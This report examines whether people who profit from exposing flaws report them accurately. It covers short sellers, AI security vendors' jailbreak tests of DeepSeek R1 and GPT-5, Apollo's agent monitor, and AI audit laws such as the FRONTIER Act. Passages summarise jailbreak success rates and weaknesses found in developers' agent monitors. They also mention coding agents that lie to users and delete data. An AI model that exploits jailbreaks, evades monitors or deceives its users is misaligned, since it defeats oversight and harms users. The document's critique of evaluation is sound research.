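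Other activists have already changed their warnings. Muddy Waters used to say that it intended to start closing "a substantial majority" of its position when it published, and has since added "possibly all". Kerrisdale Capital told readers to assume that it had shorted heavily just before publishing and would buy back heavily just after. Such warnings are more honest than Left's, but they don't remove the incentive to exaggerate. The coin-jar experiments described earlier suggest that some people feel freer to mislead people they have warned.

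### Published reports and fallen prices

Studies of activists cover only the accusations that activists chose to publish. Suppose activists investigate 100 companies, publish reports on 20 and are right about 15 of those. Their published accusations are 75% accurate, which is what a reader of those reports needs to know. But that figure doesn't cover the 80 companies they left alone, some of which may also be frauds. It also can't predict how accurate they would be if someone assigned them companies at random, because much of their success may come from picking suspicious targets (see the earlier calculation about false alarms).

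Researchers also tend to study well-known activists, who become well known partly by being right. Those who failed early and gave up are less likely to appear in the data. Mitts's study partly avoids this problem by including obscure authors, which may be one reason its results are so much worse.

The usual measures of accuracy can be wrong in both directions. A false report can frighten lenders and customers, and the damage may then look like confirmation. A true report can also look false for years, and Zatarra's report on Wirecard would have seemed a false alarm if judged by the company's share price in late 2018.

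A share price that stays low is also weak evidence that an accusation was accurate. Grizzly Research's *Defamation Lawsuits Against Activist Short Sellers And The Future Stock Performance* covers about 1,100 activist reports published between January 2018 and August 2025. The target sued the publisher over only 24 of them, and in all 24 cases the company's shares failed to make a lasting recovery against the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Grizzly is an activist short seller and benefits if investors take a lawsuit as a sign of guilt. The result is consistent with that view, but many honest companies also do worse than the index, and a long legal fight with a critic is unlikely to help a company's shares.

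Left's report on Evergrande, a Chinese property developer, shows how hard it can be to settle whether an accusation was right. In 2012 he claimed that the company was insolvent and had misled investors. In 2016 a Hong Kong tribunal found the report false or misleading and banned him from trading there for five years. Evergrande defaulted on its debts in 2021, and Chinese regulators later found that its main subsidiary had overstated its revenue by about $78 billion in 2019 and 2020. Left may well have noticed a real weakness long before most investors did. But the fraud regulators identified took place years after his report, so it does not show that the accounts he attacked in 2012 were false.

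## Do people who profit from finding AI flaws report real ones?

Security companies and traders who gain from bad news about a product have mostly reported real flaws. They have been less reliable about how serious the flaws are and whether rival products are better. There is less evidence about campaigners, because many of their warnings are predictions that nobody can test yet.

### Companies that sell the remedy

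When the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, several security companies quickly published alarming test results. Cisco drew 50 harmful requests at random from HarmBench, a public collection of 400. It used a program that searches for jailbreaks, which are ways to make a model comply with requests it is supposed to refuse. R1 complied with all 50. Cisco urged businesses to use third-party guardrails (protective filters around a model) and mentioned that its own product, AI Defense, used a similar method to the one in its test.

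Cisco's attacks on DeepSeek's R1 succeeded on all 50 requests. According to SecurityWeek, Cisco's success rate was 26% against OpenAI's o1 and between 36% and 96% against the other models. The difference between R1 and the next weakest model is only two requests (50 against 48), which could easily be chance. The difference between R1 and o1 (50 against 13) is far too large to be chance. Cisco also suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods might have compromised the model's safety, but its test could not distinguish the effect of those methods from a simple lack of safety work.

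A US government test later supported the main finding. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (September 2025) reports that a newer version of R1 complied with 94% of malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. The government doesn't sell guardrails, but it had its own interest in the result, and the commerce secretary used the announcement to promote American AI.

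Tests without jailbreaks gave much lower figures. In *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1* (2025), R1 gave unsafe answers to almost 12% of 1,260 unsafe prompts. DeepSeek, which had no reason to exaggerate the bare model's unsafe rate, put it above 20% in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). With the company's risk filter, the rate was around 10%, about the same as o1's.

These results are compatible with Cisco's. R1 refused most direct harmful requests but complied when someone attacked it. *Security Stress Test*, by the research group FAR.AI, reports an extreme version of this pattern in a later model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which blocked every direct harmful request, while attackers succeeded 98% to 100% of the time. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* explains that the government tested copies of DeepSeek's models that it ran itself. The government's figures therefore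 don't cover any filters on DeepSeek's own service.

The summary of the *DeepSeek Safety Report* by Enkrypt AI, another security company, said R1 was 11 times as likely as o1 to produce harmful output, four times as toxic as GPT-4o and three times as biased as Claude 3 Opus. A company that picks a different rival model for each measure can nearly always find a large multiple. Multiples also hide the underlying rates, since 11 times as likely could mean 11% instead of 1%, or 55% instead of 5%. TechRadar's *Experts warn DeepSeek is 11 times more dangerous than other AI chatbots* exaggerated further by applying a comparison with one model on one measure to chatbots in general. In Capacity Media's *DeepSeek 'highly vulnerable' to generating harmful content, study reveals*, Enkrypt advised that guardrails and continuous monitoring are essential.

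Promptfoo, a third seller of security tools, reported in its *DeepSeek R1 Security Report* that R1 passed an average of 53.5% of the company's tests across 39 categories. So the same model failed about 12%, 47% or 100% of the time, depending on the test.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, explain why such percentages often can't be compared. One reason is that testers make different numbers of attempts. If an attack works 1% of the time, a tester who makes 392 attempts has a 98% chance of at least one success. A tester who counts that as a success will report a far higher rate than one who tries once. Another reason is that some requests classed as harmful are harmless. The researchers looked at ten requests from one widely used set that were supposed to break OpenAI's rules on political activity, and judged that only one clearly would.

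The grader, whether human or automated, can also distort a comparison. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models each give harmful answers half the time, and an automated grader judges 80% of each model's answers correctly. Because it makes different kinds of mistakes on each model, it marks 60% of one model's answers as harmful and 46% of the other's. Most of these researchers work for Microsoft, which sells AI and might want people to doubt alarming test results, but anyone can check the arithmetic.

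### SPLX on GPT-5, and Cisco again

In August 2025, the day after OpenAI released GPT-5, the security company SPLX declared it "nearly unusable for enterprise out of the box". SPLX's *GPT-5 Under Fire* (2025) describes more than 1,000 attack scenarios, which the company ran with three sets of standing instructions to the model. Higher scores are better:

| Standing instructions | GPT-5 overall | GPT-5 security | GPT-5 safety | GPT-4o overall |
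|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 2 | 14 | 29 |
| Basic safety instructions | 57 | 43 | 57 | 81 |
| SPLX's own instructions | 55 | 55 | 52 | 97 |

The "nearly unusable" verdict rests on the first row, where GPT-5 had no instructions, but a business that builds a product on the model would normally write some. Part of the score was for "business alignment", which CyberScoop says includes refusing tasks outside the model's domain. A model with no instructions has no way to identify its domain, and GPT-4o also scored zero on this measure.

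SPLX's figures only partly support its sales pitch. It claimed that its instructions brought GPT-5 to "enterprise-grade" safety, but the model's overall score was slightly lower with them than with basic safety instructions, though they did help GPT-4o. Adding the basic instructions cut GPT-4o's security score from 82 to 52, an odd result that suggests the scores are noisy or depend heavily on the grading.

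SecurityWeek's *Red Teams Jailbreak GPT-5 With Ease, Warn It’s ‘Nearly Unusable’ for Enterprise* reports that a second company, NeuralTrust, also broke GPT-5's safeguards within a day. This confirms that the model had exploitable weaknesses, but not that it was unusable for businesses.

Security companies can improve their testing methods and still have a commercial interest in alarming results. In May 2026, two Cisco researchers warned in *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) that a single success rate from one-message attacks may be too little to base security decisions on. The ranking of the models changed when they added longer conversations. This usefully corrects the way many companies advertise their tests. The report also serves Cisco's commercial interest, since according to its subtitle, leading closed models "collapse under iterative pressure".

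### Apollo sells evaluations and a monitor

Apollo Research has a financial incentive to understate AI flaws because it normally asks the developers it evaluates to pay for the work. It also has an incentive to exaggerate them because it sells Watcher, a tool that monitors AI agents. Apollo Research (2026) announced in January that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social mission. It had raised money from investors and was setting up a separate product team.

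Apollo launched Watcher the next month. Apollo Research's *Apollo x Tailscale* (2026) tells potential customers that coding agents lie to their users, introduce security holes and delete data, but doesn't report how often. Apollo's researchers study the same kinds of misbehaviour. In September, its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, told the US Senate that tools for detecting misaligned AI were getting worse, according to Apollo Research's blog. He may well be right, but he would also gain if people bought better tools.

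The overlap was closest when Apollo tested the monitoring systems that Anthropic and OpenAI had built for their own coding agents. A weakness in a built-in monitor is a reason to buy a separate one. However, Apollo Research's *From Research to Product* says Apollo is working with OpenAI to fix the vulnerabilities it found in September 2026. OpenAI would have little reason to work on flaws it thought Apollo had invented. Apollo has since said it is moving from this kind of testing towards embedded evaluation.

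Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) forbids investment from organisations that Apollo evaluates and pay that depends on results. Staff with a financial interest in a developer must stay out of its evaluation. These rules cover developers' money, but the published version predates Apollo's own product, Watcher, and doesn't cover Apollo's interest in it. Apollo has reserved board seats for directors who are independent of its investors and may put the mission first. Its separate product team may also help, but similar barriers between rating and consulting did not remove the bias at Indian rating agencies.

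Hobbhahn argues in *The case for AGI safety products* that some products can both make money and reduce the danger from advanced AI, though he accepts that much safety research belongs in nonprofits or governments. As with METR's free tokens, Apollo's conflict of interest is documented, but so far no one has shown that it distorted a finding.

### Hendrycks and the California bill

A law that requires audits creates customers for auditors, so people who campaign for such laws may profit from them. Dan Hendrycks faced this accusation in 2024. He directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that warns that AI could cause human extinction. The centre's lobbying arm co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest AI models. Hendrycks had also co-founded Gray Swan, a red-teaming company whose other founders include Zico Kolter.

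In *The Conflict of Interest at the Heart of CA's AI Bill*, Gorrell (2024) pointed out that Gray Swan had launched publicly that week with tools that seemed suited to producing the audit data the bill would require. Gray Swan replied that it was not an audit company, would not become one, and did not depend on the bill for its business model. Hendrycks gave up his entire stake in the company anyway and stayed on as an unpaid adviser. The blog Astral Codex Ten, which is sympathetic to him, values the stake at about $20 million.

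Gorrell had found a real conflict of interest, because a law requiring developers to test their models more thoroughly could have raised demand for Gray Swan's tools even if the company never signed an audit. There is much less evidence that money explained Hendrycks's views. Fortune (2024) reports that he gave up his shares before Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. Hendrycks also told TIME that he took a salary of $1 a year and no shares for advising Elon Musk's AI company, xAI.

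Hendrycks kept working with Gray Swan after selling his shares, and a founder may want his company to succeed even when he no longer owns any of it. But readers could judge his arguments for the bill themselves, because he made them publicly and they didn't rely on evidence that only he had seen. His conflict would have mattered more if he had written the standard that auditors' tools had to meet.

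### Campaigners who depend on donations

Watchdog groups face a broader version of the same charge, that frightening people brings in donations. In October 2025, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, and Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, separately alleged that some AI safety advocates were serving themselves or their billionaire backers. The groups called the allegations an attempt to intimidate critics (Zeff, 2025, *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*).

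Groups that rely on donations have an incentive to exaggerate their warnings, because donors usually give before anyone has confirmed a warning and seldom ask for their money back if it turns out to be wrong. But a need for donations doesn't show that a particular warning is false, and OpenAI has more money at stake in AI regulation than its critics do. Opponents of regulation have exaggerated too. Zeff recalls that some venture capital firms spread rumours in 2024 that SB 1047 would send startup founders to jail.

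Nobody has checked a large sample of watchdogs' claims the way researchers have checked short sellers' reports. If a watchdog says a company broke a published promise, readers can still compare the promise with what the company did. But neither the watchdog's finances nor any test available today can settle a claim that AI will probably kill everyone.

### Betting on security flaws

In August 2016 the short seller Muddy Waters announced that pacemakers and other heart devices made by St. Jude Medical had dangerous security flaws. The research came from MedSec, a security company that had taken its findings to Muddy Waters without telling St. Jude and would share in the profits if St. Jude's shares fell. The shares lost about 5% that day.

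St. Jude denied the claims and sued. Researchers at the University of Michigan examined part of the evidence and found it inconclusive, because a device working normally could show the same error messages. But in January 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) confirmed that attackers could exploit flaws in St. Jude's home transmitters to interfere with patients' implants. The FDA knew of no patients harmed. That August it approved a security update for about 465,000 pacemakers in the United States.

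The FDA also found that St. Jude had not properly acted on an outside security assessment it had commissioned in 2014. The assessor had therefore raised concerns two years before the short seller did, but the public had not heard about them.

Muddy Waters was wrong about the consequences. It had said there was a strong possibility that St. Jude would lose nearly half its revenue for about two years. The FDA advised patients to keep using the devices, and Abbott Laboratories completed its $25 billion purchase of St. Jude.

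In March 2018, a short seller's forecast was even more out of proportion to the flaws reported. CTS Labs, a little-known Israeli company, published 13 flaws in AMD's chips after giving AMD less than a day's warning, whereas security researchers often allow 90 days. Its disclaimer said that it might have a financial interest in the companies it wrote about. The same day, the short seller Viceroy Research, co-founded by Fraser Perring, who had worked on the Zatarra report on Wirecard, declared AMD's shares worthless and predicted bankruptcy.

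The flaws were real. CTS had paid another security company, Trail of Bits, to check them, and AMD confirmed them a week later. But an attacker could use them only after gaining administrator rights over the computer, and AMD said it would release fixes within weeks. Trail of Bits saw no immediate danger to most users.

MedSec and CTS studied products that anybody could buy. People with inside access to AI companies can make safer bets because they may know what will happen. In February 2026, OpenAI dismissed an employee for using confidential information to bet on prediction markets, where people stake money on events such as the release date of a model. An embedded evaluator could learn similar secrets. If a test went badly, the evaluator could bet on a delayed launch and would then have a reason to write a report that caused the delay.

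### Paying for confirmed flaws

People who find flaws can earn money in ways that depend to very different degrees on being right:

| Reward | Who decides whether the flaw is real? | Does the finder profit from a false report? |
|---|---|---|
| Bug bounty | Usually the company with the flaw | No |
| SEC whistleblower award | The SEC and the courts | No |
| Short position | Investors at first, then events | Yes, by closing the position early |
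| Sale of protection | The customer | Yes, if the customer believes it |
| Donations | The donor | Yes, if the donor believes it |

A bug bounty is a payment for reporting a security flaw privately so that the company can fix it. The company pays only after its staff have confirmed the flaw, so the finder gains nothing by exaggerating. HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for other companies, said in 2025 that those programmes had paid $81 million over twelve months. OpenAI raised its top payment to $100,000 that year. Anthropic paid four people a total of $55,000 for getting past a new set of safeguards in a public challenge.

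False reports still take up the time of the people who check them. The project behind curl, a free data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices, had paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed flaws since 2019. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, ended the payments in January 2026 after a flood of poor reports, many written with AI. More than 15% of reports used to describe real flaws, but in 2025 fewer than 5% did. If each report takes three hours to check, finding one real flaw takes about 20 hours at the old rate and 60 at the new one.

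People sent curl bad reports because each one took almost no effort to write and might pay. Suppose a bounty is worth $1,000 and a careless report has a 5% chance of earning it. Sending that report is worth $50 on average. If the sender had to put down a $60 deposit and lost it when the report proved false, they would lose $7 on average. A careful researcher with an 80% chance of being right would still make $788 on average. A deposit would shut out people who can't spare the money, so a programme could waive it for anyone with a good record.

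The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects when their information leads to penalties of more than $1 million. In the year to September 2024 it awarded $255 million to 47 people. It received about 25,000 tips that year, more than half of them from just two individuals, so this scheme also attracts low-quality reports. The scheme's advantage over a bounty is that the accused company doesn't decide whether the accuser was right. The award also depends on the penalty, which the accuser can't set.

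Neither bounties nor whistleblower awards cover everything an AI evaluator might find. A bounty suits a flaw that someone can demonstrate, but not a judgment that a developer's safety tests were too weak. A whistleblower award requires a legal violation, and a developer might release a dangerous model without breaking any law.

### Rules for paying fault-finders

Bounty programs should pay when someone other than the developer confirms a flaw. A developer that runs its own bounty can save money and avoid embarrassment by rejecting a valid report. St. Jude's neglect of its 2014 assessment shows why finders need somewhere else to take their evidence. An outside referee could rerun the demonstration on the version that people use. Good testers often find nothing, so they also need a fixed fee for searching. Without one, they will test only systems where they expect to find flaws.

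The heart devices and AMD's chips had real flaws, but the people betting against the companies were badly wrong about how much those flaws mattered. A referee with no stake should grade a flaw's severity separately from whether it is real, based on how much harm it could do, how easily an attacker could use it, and whether rival products share it. Payment should depend on that grade. For R1, the referee could have confirmed Cisco's 50 successful attacks and added that another model had failed to block 48.

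A trader should state the size of their bet and when they plan to close it. A security company should say whether it sells a remedy for the flaw it describes. Both should also describe how they tested, and for jailbreaks the most important detail is the number of attempts. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), recommends that evaluators explain what they measured, how they measured it, and how far the results apply elsewhere. OpenAI likewise wants reports to specify the claim that a test was designed to examine.

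Evaluators who see unreleased models or internal records should not trade shares in the developer, its rivals or its suppliers, or prediction-market contracts about any of them. The ban should also cover their households and employers, and last until the information is public or out of date. It should still allow outsiders to bet on flaws they found in products anyone can buy, because such bets can pay for research the company would never fund, as they did with St. Jude. But the finder should first give the company time to protect its users.

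## What do laws and voluntary codes now demand of AI auditors?

Many of the rules for AI auditors forbid the most obvious conflicts, such as owning part of the company under audit. But they nearly always let that company choose and pay its auditor, and hardly any provide for an inspector to check the auditor's work. The most ambitious proposal, a bill in the US Congress called the FRONTIER Act, would require the verifiers of the largest AI developers to hold a government licence, which they could lose if a model they had verified turned out to be unsafe.

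### The main laws, bills and codes

Illinois's SB 315 requires yearly audits starting in 2028, but federal law may override it before then. The proposed FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own audit duties on developers for catastrophic risks. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the office of Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two lead sponsors, lists the Illinois law among those the bill is meant to override.

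Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the bill as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026 (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). OpenAI endorsed parts of it the same month, including compulsory audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that one co-sponsor wanted a committee to take up the bill in September and add rules on containing models. In early September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. If it doesn't become law before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

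The bill relies on independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that a government licenses to assess AI developers. Connecticut has a pilot programme for IVOs. A Senate bill from the Office of Sen. Warner (2026) instead provides for an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board and testing of frontier models before release.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories agree to have independent outsiders evaluate their riskiest models, with some exceptions.

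New York City has the longest experience with compulsory AI audits, though not of frontier models. Since July 2023 it has enforced Local Law 144, which lets employers use certain hiring software only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias by sex and race within the past year.

ISO/IEC 42006, a 2025 international standard, covers firms that certify how well a company manages its AI. It adds to ISO's general rules for certifiers, and most of its safeguards against conflicts of interest come from those rules.

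The AI Evaluator Forum, whose members include METR and Transluce, has written a voluntary standard called AEF-1. In September 2026 it also published an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, which more than 100 people signed.

| | FRONTIER Act: yearly audit | FRONTIER Act: IVO | EU Code | New York City | ISO/IEC 42006 and general ISO rules | Forum's letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
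| Who selects? | Developer | Developer, from licensed IVOs | Developer | Employer or software vendor | Company seeking the certificate | AI company |
| Who pays? | Developer | Developer, by implication | Developer, normally | Employer or vendor | Company seeking the certificate | Open, but funding should survive unwelcome findings |
| Ownership ban | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other | Left to regulations | General demand for independence | Auditor may have no direct or material indirect financial interest | General duty of impartiality | AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator |
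| Contingent fee ban | Yes | Left to regulations | No specific rule | No specific rule | General duty of impartiality | Yes |
| Other business | No specific rule | Left to regulations | No specific rule | Auditor may not have helped to use, develop or distribute the software | No consulting on the system it certifies | No other significant business |
| Waiting period for staff | None | None in the bill | None | None, but no job with the employer or vendor during the audit | Two years after consulting for the client | None |
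| Rotation | None | None in the bill | None | None | None | None |
| Who receives the report? | Developer, which publishes a redacted copy | Government and developer at the same time | Developer, which reports to the EU's AI Office | Employer, which publishes a summary | Client | Company's board, and the public after limited redaction |
| Who inspects the auditor? | Nobody named | US Commerce Department | Nobody named | Nobody named | Accreditation bodies | Nobody named |

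Lawmakers regulating AI have so far mostly copied the bans on holding shares in clients and charging contingent fees from Sarbanes-Oxley and the SEC's rules for company auditors. These bans are easy to follow even in a field with few evaluators.

### New York's audits and who enforces them

The New York law shows that an audit rule can achieve little without enforcement. Researchers from Cornell University and other organisations checked the websites of 391 employers after the law became enforceable. They found audit reports from 18 employers and the required notices to job applicants from 13.

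Not every missing report was a violation, because the law covers only software that replaces or substantially assists a human decision. Employers decide for themselves whether theirs does, so an outsider who finds no report can't tell whether the employer broke the law, decided the law didn't apply, or doesn't use such software.

The city department responsible for the law relied mainly on complaints, and it received only two in about two years, according to a December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller. Job applicants seldom know which software rejected them, so they have little basis for a complaint. The department also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations.

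New York's fairly strict independence rules bar people from auditing if they have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor, or if they helped develop the software. But the rules have no effect if employers never commission an audit, and fines of $500 to $1,500 give a large employer little reason to commission one. The FRONTIER Act's fines on developers are much larger, at up to $1 million per violation for each day it continues.

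### Two kinds of audit in the FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would make large developers hire an auditor every year to check whether they followed their own published safety framework. A developer counts as large if, over the past three years, it had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Very large developers, with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion, would also have to hire an IVO to judge whether the framework and the company's safeguards were good enough.

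An IVO would therefore have the harder job of deciding whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, a judgment on which two competent IVOs could easily disagree. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident.

The bill's clearest conflict rules apply only to the yearly auditor. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on its findings. For IVOs, the bill leaves the rules to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have 180 days to write them. Those rules must require IVOs to report their funding sources and check their staff and leaders for independence from the AI industry. The Under Secretary could also ban financial interests and pay that depends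 on findings, but the bill doesn't require it.

The bill also doesn't define "financial interest". The phrase plainly covers shares, but it may not cover a consulting contract. If it doesn't, a firm could help write a developer's safety framework and later audit whether the developer had followed it, much as Andersen audited deals it had helped Enron design. The ban also doesn't cover an auditor's financial ties to the developer's competitors. If Anthropic still owns part of Goodfire, it couldn't hire Goodfire for its yearly audit, but OpenAI could.

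An IVO would have to report at least every six months and send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. This would improve on current practice. For example, OpenAI had to approve METR's June report on GPT-5.6 Sol before anyone else could read it. The bill doesn't forbid an IVO from showing a developer an early draft, but the developer could not stop the final report from reaching the government.

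The developer would publish the IVO's report within 30 days. It could make redactions to protect things such as trade secrets and security, but would have to explain them. A state or federal attorney general who thought the redactions too broad could ask the Under Secretary to review them. The IVO would also have to describe any important limits on its access. If these rules had applied to METR's November report on Anthropic, readers might have seen no more of the evidence, but a government official could have read all of it.

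The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" an IVO's findings. This would resemble the back-checks in Gujarat if a different IVO did it, but the bill doesn't require that, and the Under Secretary would choose which findings to check instead of drawing them at random. No one would recheck the yearly auditors' findings in this way.

Very large developers would keep considerable power over their IVOs. The bill's rules on IVOs don't stop a developer from replacing one that criticises it. The government would already have the critical report, so it could at least ask why the developer replaced the IVO.

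It might not have the staff to ask. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes that the bill, unlike a June draft, has no section setting up the office that would license IVOs and sets aside no money for it. The Under Secretary appears only in the definitions and in the duties that follow. The bill lets the office charge developers fees, but only to cover the cost of keeping a register of them. New York's experience suggests that staff and funding matter at least as much as the wording of the conflict rules.

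### Would the licence rule reward excessive warnings?

The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified failed to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level, even if no catastrophe had occurred. The IVO could keep its licence only by proving that it had reported the relevant weakness and recommended an adequate correction, and that the failure occurred because the developer did not make that correction.

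Fathom, an organisation that promotes IVOs, praises the power to revoke a licence when a verifier's work "does not hold up in the field". Under the bill, an IVO could lose its licence for missing a flaw that nobody knew how to detect, even if it followed its approved methods perfectly. The bill lists no penalty aimed at an IVO that raises too many alarms, unless it knowingly misrepresents something or departs from its approved methods.

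This gives an IVO a reason to report even doubtful flaws. If only money mattered, it would gain by issuing a warning whenever:

(chance the flaw is real) × (chance of losing the licence over it) × (value of the licence) > (added chance of losing the client) × (value of the client)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each client is worth $10 million to an IVO and that a warning raises the chance of losing the client by 10 percentage points. The warning then costs the IVO $1 million on average. The licence is worth as much as all its clients together. The table gives the lowest chance of a real flaw at which a warning pays:

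| Chance of losing the licence if the IVO stays silent about a real flaw | IVO with five clients | IVO with one client |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4% | 20% |
| 10% | 20% | 100% |

With five clients and a strict regulator, the IVO would report any suspected flaw with more than a 4% chance of being real. Of 25 warnings at that level, about one would be a real flaw. With one client and a lax regulator, the IVO would gain nothing from reporting a flaw, even one it was certain about.

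Frontier AI is probably closer to the second case. Few companies meet the bill's definition of a very large developer, so an IVO may have only one or two clients. The regulator may also hesitate to revoke a licence if there are only two or three IVOs, since the developers who relied on the revoked one would need a replacement. The bill requires the Under Secretary to revoke the licence if the safeguards are found to have been inadequate, but an official who fears the consequences can avoid investigating. For most IVOs, then, client pressure is likely to outweigh the reward for warning too much.

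The wording also gives IVOs an odd incentive when they recommend corrections. If a developer makes every recommended change and the model still proves unsafe, the IVO loses its licence because its advice was inadequate, but if the developer refuses a change that would have worked, the IVO keeps its licence. An IVO that cared only about its licence would therefore recommend corrections so demanding that they would certainly work and the developer would probably refuse them.

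The IVO would be protected only if it had named the particular weakness, so it would do better to write a long list of specific warnings. The developer would have 14 days to answer, and the IVO another seven to say whether the answer was adequate. Accepting a reasonable compromise would be risky for the IVO, because a later failure could be treated as an error in its judgment.

A 4% chance of a flaw that could kill dozens of people may well deserve a warning. But when an IVO reports a doubtful flaw in the same terms as a certain one, the developer works on the wrong problem and officials learn to ignore the list. Requiring IVOs to state how likely and how serious each weakness is would reduce that harm. The Under Secretary could also order second assessments of alarming reports as well as reassuring ones, which the bill already allows.

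Losing its licence is the main penalty an IVO would face, because the FRONTIER Act protects IVOs from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they had assessed. Company auditors have no such protection. Victims could sue an IVO only for death or serious injury, and only with clear and convincing evidence that its wilful misconduct had caused the harm. A company that lost $1 billion in such an incident could not sue the IVO.

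The immunity may be necessary to get anyone to do the work, since one lawsuit over a catastrophe could bankrupt a small evaluator. But it removes most of the cost of exposure in the earlier inequality for hiding a flaw, leaving loss of the licence as the deterrent. Replacing the strict licence rule with a reasonable-care standard would be fairer and would discourage defensive warnings, but it would also weaken that deterrent unless Congress narrowed the immunity too.

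### Europe's Code and the Commission's own evaluators

The EU Code asks developers to find qualified independent evaluators for models that could pose large-scale risks. A developer can skip this step if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe. It can also go ahead without outside evaluators if it searched early and found none who were qualified, for instance after a public call open for 20 business days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty in its own assessment.

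The second exception is sensible while evaluators are scarce, but it gives developers some room to avoid scrutiny. A developer that offers low pay, little time or strict limits on publication may find that nobody suitable applies. The AI Office could guard against this by asking to see the terms the developer offered.

The European Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The developer then neither picks nor hires the evaluator, so this arrangement differs most clearly from the others in the table. The Future of Life Institute (2026), commenting on draft rules for these evaluations, welcomes a clause that would give the Commission access to a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) and the computers that run it, along with every level of access that the developer's own employees have. Evaluators who can demand such access have much less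 reason to keep the developer happy. But the Commission can carry out these evaluations only as often as its budget and staff allow, and they don't replace the ones that developers commission.

### Voluntary codes

In its letter, the AI Evaluator Forum sets stricter conditions than most of the laws do. Besides the limits on ownership, fees and other business, it asks companies to give access to several evaluators with different views and to let them publish their disagreements. It also asks companies to let evaluators contact the board directly and talk privately with staff, both of which would help Apollo in its work at OpenAI.

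Accenture would have trouble meeting the letter's conditions at Anthropic, because the two companies announced a partnership in December 2025 to help large businesses adopt Anthropic's models, which looks like "other significant commercial business". METR and Transluce are in a better position, as neither takes fees for its current embedded work. That is partly because evaluators like them helped write the conditions. Excluding consultancies also excludes some of the nonprofits' competitors, though this doesn't make the condition a bad one.

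METR's own policy has stricter rules about money than the letter does, since it also rules out donations from developers' employees. Its rules about people are more flexible. Its test of what a reasonable outsider would think can catch conflicts missing from any list, but METR applies the test to itself.

The January 2026 proposals by Brundage and colleagues include a rule on equity held by lead auditors, the people who direct an audit. Shares are easy to define and check, so such a rule needs less judgment than METR's test. Focusing on leads also makes it easier to staff a team in a small field. But a specialist working under the lead may run the test that decides the result, and the lead may not know enough to notice if that specialist has been lenient with the company.

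Developers have made weaker commitments. The Frontier Model Forum says its members use outside assessments "where appropriate", which leaves the decision to the developer.

Governments have also begun to address the lack of agreed audit methods. The FRONTIER Act would require auditors to follow "generally accepted" approaches in their yearly audits, but frontier AI has few of those. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from a network of nine countries and the European Union, offers guidance to third-party evaluators and aims for shared ways of measuring advanced AI. Shared methods would also help with conflicts of interest, because readers could see when an evaluator had departed from them.

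### The gaps in AEF-1

AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for an evaluation to count as independent and includes a checklist for evaluators to complete. METR, Transluce and the biosecurity group SecureBio are among the first to use it. Bak-Coleman argues that the 19-page document omits protections that medical journals cover in about one page, and that almost none of its 39 references are to research on conflicts of interest outside AI.

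According to Bak-Coleman, no specific question on the AEF-1 checklist would reveal any of the facts in the following hypothetical case. A man helps found an AI company with his father's money, gives his shares to his sister, and leaves to start an evaluation group funded by his father's charity. While he is evaluating his old company, it offers him a job at four times his salary.

The wording of AEF-1 mostly supports him, though it also contains a general duty that he gives little weight:

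| Possible conflict | What AEF-1 asks for | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work" for the developer or a direct competitor | Recent jobs, past consulting and job offers |
| Family | Specific mention of shares that a spouse, partner or dependant holds directly | Shares held by a sibling, parent or friend |
| Competitors | Disclosure of a competitor's stake in the evaluator | A ban on control by a competitor |
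| Donors | That the developer did not control the evaluator's organisation or finances | Donors' own investments in AI companies |
| Future access | No specific question | The hope that the developer will invite the evaluator back |

AEF-1 also says that evaluators must have "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation". This almost certainly covers a job offer from the company under evaluation. METR disclosed its team member's job talks with Anthropic.

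But a general duty depends on people recognising their own conflicts, and the research on unintentional bias suggests they do this badly. A direct question about past jobs would have covered Tom Cunningham's recent work at OpenAI without anyone having to decide whether it was relevant. The journal *PNAS* asks authors about the previous 48 months, and AEF-1 could easily include a similar question.

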